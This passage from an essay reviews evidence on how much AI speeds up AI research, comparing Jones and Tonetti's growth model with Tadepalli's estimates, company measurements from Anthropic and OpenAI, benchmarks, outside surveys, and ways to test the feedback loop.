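These preliminary figures come from a draft of March 2026, and they have varied between versions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), written earlier that month, quotes forecasts from the paper that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. By July, the paper's fastest path had growth reaching 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

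Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, and objects that Jones and Tonetti assume too slow a pace of automation. A comparison with Tadepalli shows how large this disagreement is. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks in the economy that only people could do fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, or by about 1.7 percent a year. Tadepalli's figures imply that better software alone reduces the human-only share of AI research by almost 70 percent a year.

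The assumed strength of the weak links matters less here. Using Jones and Tonetti's stronger weak-link effect in Tadepalli's calculation lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 1.9, which is still above the threshold. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly machines can learn the remaining tasks. Slow automation is a more reasonable assumption for nursing or electrical work than for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers.

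The historical estimates are also uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over each year. If the true rate were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of how much AI contributes to AI development. In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs* (2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. As Tadepalli notes, they published only overall shares, not the tasks or their individual ratings, so nobody outside the company can check the ratings.

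Automating a large share of research need not make it much faster. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster.

Other company figures measure activity, which can rise much faster than progress. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI can write long programs as easily as short ones, so more lines may not mean more useful work. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used to run AI systems that write code grew a hundredfold in six months. That is a sign that the company finds them useful, but it measures an input to research, not the output.

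Anthropic has also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models it released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Comparing decisions comes closer to measuring research skill than counting lines of code does, but decisions are only one part of a research project.

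The companies' own benchmark tests give mixed results. On optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a measured result, AI systems generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Benchmark problems also differ from those that come up when a company trains a real model.

Evidence from outside the companies is thinner. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gain from AI at 1.4-fold to twofold, well below the fourfold that Anthropic's staff reported. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts to have AI do research on its own and found weaknesses both in judging what was worth doing and in carrying it out. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often AI research fails.

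A better test of the feedback would measure how much more research a team finishes when it switches to a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would also show how far one can replace the other. They admit this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, and cheapest to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.
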